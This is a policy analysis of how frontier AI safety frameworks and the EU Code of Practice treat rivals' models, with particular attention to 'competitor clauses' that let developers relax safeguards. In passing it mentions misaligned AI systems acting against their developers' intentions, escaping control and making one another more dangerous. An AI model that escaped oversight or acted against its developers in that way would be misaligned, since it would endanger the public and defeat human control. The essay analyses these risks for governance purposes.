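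Existing proposals for "risk budgets" do not solve this problem. *CENTRY* (2026) sets limits for the components of one AI system. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a budget that lets a company choose the cheapest combination of safeguards that brings its system's risk down to an acceptable level. An industry-wide cap could allow the same flexibility. A model whose safeguards prevented attackers from gaining anything would use none of the budget, and better public defences could free some of it for later releases.

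### Absolute risk tiers

Caputo and colleagues would prefer to classify systems by expected harm, in tiers that might run from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. A company would not deploy a system that it could not bring down to an acceptable tier. Rivals' models could still affect the estimate, but a small increase in risk over those models would not by itself justify release.

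Other industries have limits of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the American aviation standard, which allows at most one failure that would prevent safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

AI companies are far from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. The estimates are also rough. Anterola and colleagues used two methods for attacks on large companies, and the results differed by a factor of about seven, which could easily span more than one tier. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers for this reason, larger where measurement is poor or the tier is more severe.

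Caputo and colleagues want governments and the public to choose the limits, because companies under competitive pressure have a reason to choose lenient ones. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a possible division of labour in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set in advance.

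Even an absolute limit can allow risk creep if it applies to one model at a time. Twenty models that each carry an independent one-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe together carry a yearly chance of about 2%. For misuse, adding the models' risks could overstate the total, because an attacker may need only one model. It could also understate the total if attackers combine models with different strengths. So a regulator would have to estimate the risk from all the models together.

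In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR proposed attempting this for a different kind of risk, through regular assessments of whether the frontier AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. A similar assessment of misuse would also need information about malicious groups and their ability to use AI, which Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed to collect than AI companies.

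## Relaxing safeguards because another developer's model is available

A framework can use one baseline to decide whether a developer has to act (the threshold baseline) and another to decide how strong the safeguards must be once a model has crossed the threshold (the safeguard baseline). The second baseline matters because safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can turn to another company's model. A framework can keep the threshold baseline fixed while allowing the safeguard baseline to change.

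Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates its capability thresholds from its rule about rivals' models more fully than other frameworks do. Google DeepMind named no comparison in February 2025, but in a footnote to the April 2026 version it defines the misuse thresholds relative to "a baseline without generative AI". Rivals' models therefore cannot affect whether a Google model crosses a threshold. Once a model crosses one, Google considers what other public models can do and how well their developers guard them. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and poorly guarded. OpenAI combines a 2021 baseline for its biology threshold with a similar rule about rivals.

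In the watch example, a frozen baseline requires safeguards on a model that takes beginners from 4% to 12%, even if a rival's model already does the same. But if the developer chooses those safeguards based on current tools, it may conclude that weak safeguards are enough. Someone who read only the threshold would then think the framework is stricter than it is.

A *competitor clause* lets a developer relax its safeguards when another developer's comparable model lacks them. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in their thresholds or general risk assessments, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did so in provisions about safeguards.

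### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk". It covers the case where another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
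- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The last condition is a sensible defence against a race to the bottom, because if two companies both follow it, neither can make its safeguards weaker than the other's. But it does little if the rival has published an open-weight model with no safeguards, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The second condition then limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but OpenAI does not define "meaningfully". Because OpenAI counts only very large disasters as severe harm, an increase in smaller attacks might not count.

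Even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, using public evidence about other developers' safeguards. OpenAI does not require rigorous confirmation or a public announcement for this step. It would be safer to apply all four conditions whenever a rival's model changes the group's conclusion.

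### Anthropic's clause, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first clause covered a much rarer situation. According to Williams and colleagues, the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with governments. The example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. The policy allowed this because Anthropic might need a powerful model for defence, not because safeguards would have become pointless.

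That second reason appeared in October 2024, in version 2.0. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of its thresholds without equivalent measures, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It argued that it would add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the other developer.

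Anthropic replaced this clause in February 2026, in version 3.0, with an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". GovAI explains that Anthropic previously started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not have similar ones, whereas it now starts with a lower level of future safeguards and promises more if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

In the current version, Anthropic makes three such promises. First, if it alone has a "highly capable" model, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying as needed. Third, if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt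 at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard, though not necessarily by delaying.

The first two promises do not cover what may be the most likely case, in which Anthropic is level with several competitors and one of them lacks strong safeguards. Neither promise applies there because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

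The burden of proof has also moved. If OpenAI cannot find out how well a rival guards its model, it cannot use its clause, and its safeguards stay as they are. The same uncertainty can leave Anthropic's safeguards where they started, because Anthropic would lack the "strong evidence" that would require it to do more. Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

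Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known kinds of biological weapon, whatever its competitors do. This is stricter than version 2.2 of the policy, under which a careless competitor could have been a reason to lower them. The first two promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so they do not concern weapons. Anthropic will not promise to adopt on its own the stronger protections it recommends to the whole industry, such as security against better-resourced thieves.

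GovAI adds a point about honesty to Anthropic's own argument that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. If Anthropic had kept its commitment to pause and relied on the old clause to escape it, the company would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. That incentive remains, since Anthropic can still use a marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead, but the rules for its Risk Reports now require it to explain that argument publicly.

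### Google's changing provisions

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had no competitor clause. In February 2025 the company added a broad one, saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues report that Google DeepMind removed this sentence in September 2025. It kept a narrower provision allowing it to adjust its recommended security levels for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

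In the April 2026 version, Google counts rivals' models as one of several factors when judging the risk that remains after safeguards. The others include how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. This is a reasonable way to assess risk, but it makes the influence of any one factor hard to see. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not require its own safeguards to be more protective than the rival's, although the rival in Google's example has less effective safeguards.

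Google has a separate rule for security, meaning protection against theft of the model. Google may judge a model's security adequate if it is at least as strong as that of other models with similar capabilities. Google doesn't say which other models. If a similar model is available to download, that model has no protection against theft, so any level of security would match it.

Google does not list rivals' models as a factor when it judges deployment safeguards against misaligned AI systems, which might act against their developers' intentions. It makes sense to distinguish misalignment from misuse here, because an attacker who already has one model may gain nothing from a second, but each additional misaligned system could itself cause harm.

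### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, includes a similar comparison. It appears in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which concerns only what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

The chapter distinguishes security measures, which stop people from stealing a model or getting unauthorised access to it, from safety measures, such as filters and monitoring, which limit what the model does for its users. A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to" those of at least one model that anyone can download, but a model that only equals the best open-weight model is not exempt.

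The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But the chapter does not specify whether an exempt model must be worse at everything, and a model that is weaker overall could still be better at one dangerous task. The exemption also covers more models with each strong open-weight release. If Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June 2026 model overall, as it roughly did on AISI's cyber ranges, companies could stop protecting any closed model clearly weaker than Anthropic's.

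The rule is also easy to misstate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, applies its security requirement only to models whose capabilities are "not inferior to those of at least one open ...". Read literally, this covers any model as good as the worst open-weight model, which means nearly every model, whereas the Code exempts any model worse than the best open-weight one.

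There is no such exemption for safety measures. Developers must make sure that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, which suggests that they can't excuse those risks by pointing to a careless rival. But they set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the chapter lists other models' capabilities among the information they may gather. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether a developer may use competitors' models to justify weaker safety measures.

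The chapter lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, they can skip the independent external evaluations. The reference model must either have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the chapter came out. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Comparing a new model with a dangerous one therefore doesn't reduce the work required.

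If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. OpenAI's clause sets no deadline for restoring safeguards if the reason for relaxing them disappears, for example because a careless rival improves its own safeguards or withdraws its model.

### Why a developer might reasonably relax

Suppose a rival has published an open-weight model that takes beginners to 12%, and every beginner knows about it and can run it. A developer with an equally capable model could spend a year perfecting its safeguards without preventing any repairs. Meanwhile, its filters would block some legitimate requests, like those Hugging Face made after its break-in.

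The money and staff devoted to safeguards could do more good elsewhere, perhaps on defences that work against every model. Google similarly says that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Safeguards also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, although Williams and colleagues point out that strong ones can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future regulation, and protect its reputation if something goes wrong.

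Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor has had more deaths. This comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, because a badly maintained plane endangers its passengers however many other bad planes there are, whereas an attacker who already has one suitable model may not need another. Their other comparison, with laboratories that handle viruses, is closer, because one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and no regulator checks an AI company's judgement in the same way.

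### Three judgements about a rival's model

The case for relaxing safeguards depends on facts about another developer's model. Williams and colleagues divide the decision into three judgements and explain how a developer could get each one wrong.

The developer first has to decide whether the rival's model has crossed the relevant threshold. This is hard even with a developer's own models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, the developer may have to rely on published scores, which can be incomplete, come from different tests, or exaggerate what the model can do. If the developer overestimates the rival's model, it may remove safeguards from the only model that could really help an attacker.

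It then has to decide whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and a tester cannot detect all of them by questioning the model. A model might answer a dangerous question because its developer prefers to watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Another might answer badly because its developer removed the relevant material from the training data. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can rigorously measure the strength of their own safeguards, let alone compare them with a rival's.

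Last, the developer has to decide that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. To do this, it has to define "meaningful" and estimate how attackers would respond. Williams and colleagues add that competitive pressure and ordinary bias may lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate other companies'.

These errors matter more when there are many rivals, because one mistaken judgement is enough to lead a developer to relax its safeguards. Suppose a developer assesses ten well-guarded models and, for each one, has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is equally capable and poorly guarded. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 40%. The developer could reduce that chance by asking an outside body to test the rival's model. Companies have also evaluated one another's models, and could do so before relying on a competitor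 clause.

### When the total risk would still rise

Even if the first two judgements are correct, the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues, who list these conditions, consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

The watch example shows how much this can matter. Let b be the success rate without either model, p the rate with one of them, and p₂ the rate with both. Let a be the share of beginners who know about the rival's model and can use it. If the developer's safeguards work perfectly, removing them raises the overall success rate by

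(1 − a) × (p − b) + a × (p₂ − p)

The first part comes from people who could not use the rival's model, and the second from people who can now use both. The table assumes 1,000 beginners, with b = 4% and p = 12%.

| Situation | Repairs with safeguards | Repairs without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can use the rival's model, and using both adds nothing | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Only 600 can use it, and using both adds nothing | 88 | 120 | 32 |
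| Only 600 can use it, and using both raises success to 15% | 88 | 138 | 50 |

In all three rows the two models are equally capable, so their test scores would not differ. The developer would need to know who the attackers are and what they use. An attacker might well choose a famous chatbot over a more dangerous model they have never heard of or cannot run.

OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any change publicly, but attackers would learn from the announcement that another company has a dangerous model with weak safeguards. That could raise a, the share of attackers who know about the model. A public change is still better than a secret one, because outsiders could object and the rival might respond. But OpenAI should include the announcement's effect when it estimates the change in overall risk, and it might do better to warn the rival first.

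Some harms grow with the number of users. Williams and colleagues list bad health advice, help with suicide, and harm to users' mental health as examples. If a careless company has 10 million users and a careful one with 50 million relaxes its safeguards to match, the number of people exposed rises from 10 million to as much as 60 million. This is a strong objection to competitor clauses in general, but a weaker one to OpenAI's, which applies only to biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

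An additional risky system matters more for loss of control over AI systems, because each one adds its own chance of catastrophe. Williams and colleagues worry that several escaped systems might also make one another more dangerous. OpenAI's clause covers self-improvement, which could lead to loss of control, so its "overall risk" condition should be much harder to meet there than for a biology chatbot.

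### Has anyone used a competitor clause?

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a clause that lets it relax safeguards because another developer's model is available. GovAI noted in early 2026 that Anthropic was not lowering any of its existing safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic still wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, and its published framework documents contain no such announcement.

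The nearest case is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025. The company pointed to rivals' open-weight models, but it had concluded that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, so it had no High-level safeguards to relax and did not need the clause.

The lack of announcements is only weak evidence that rivals' models have made no difference. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google can take such models into account in an ordinary assessment. A company also has reasons not to invoke a clause openly. Williams and colleagues warn that the company could lose public trust by doing so. If it weakened safeguards it had once thought necessary and somebody was harmed, it would also struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

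A company can also rewrite its policy before it needs the clause. Anthropic did this in 2026, giving up its commitment to pause without having to declare that a particular competitor had passed a threshold with weak safeguards. But the old clause would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and lobby the US government when it lowered its safeguards, and rewriting the policy in advance made it less likely that Anthropic would have to do either.
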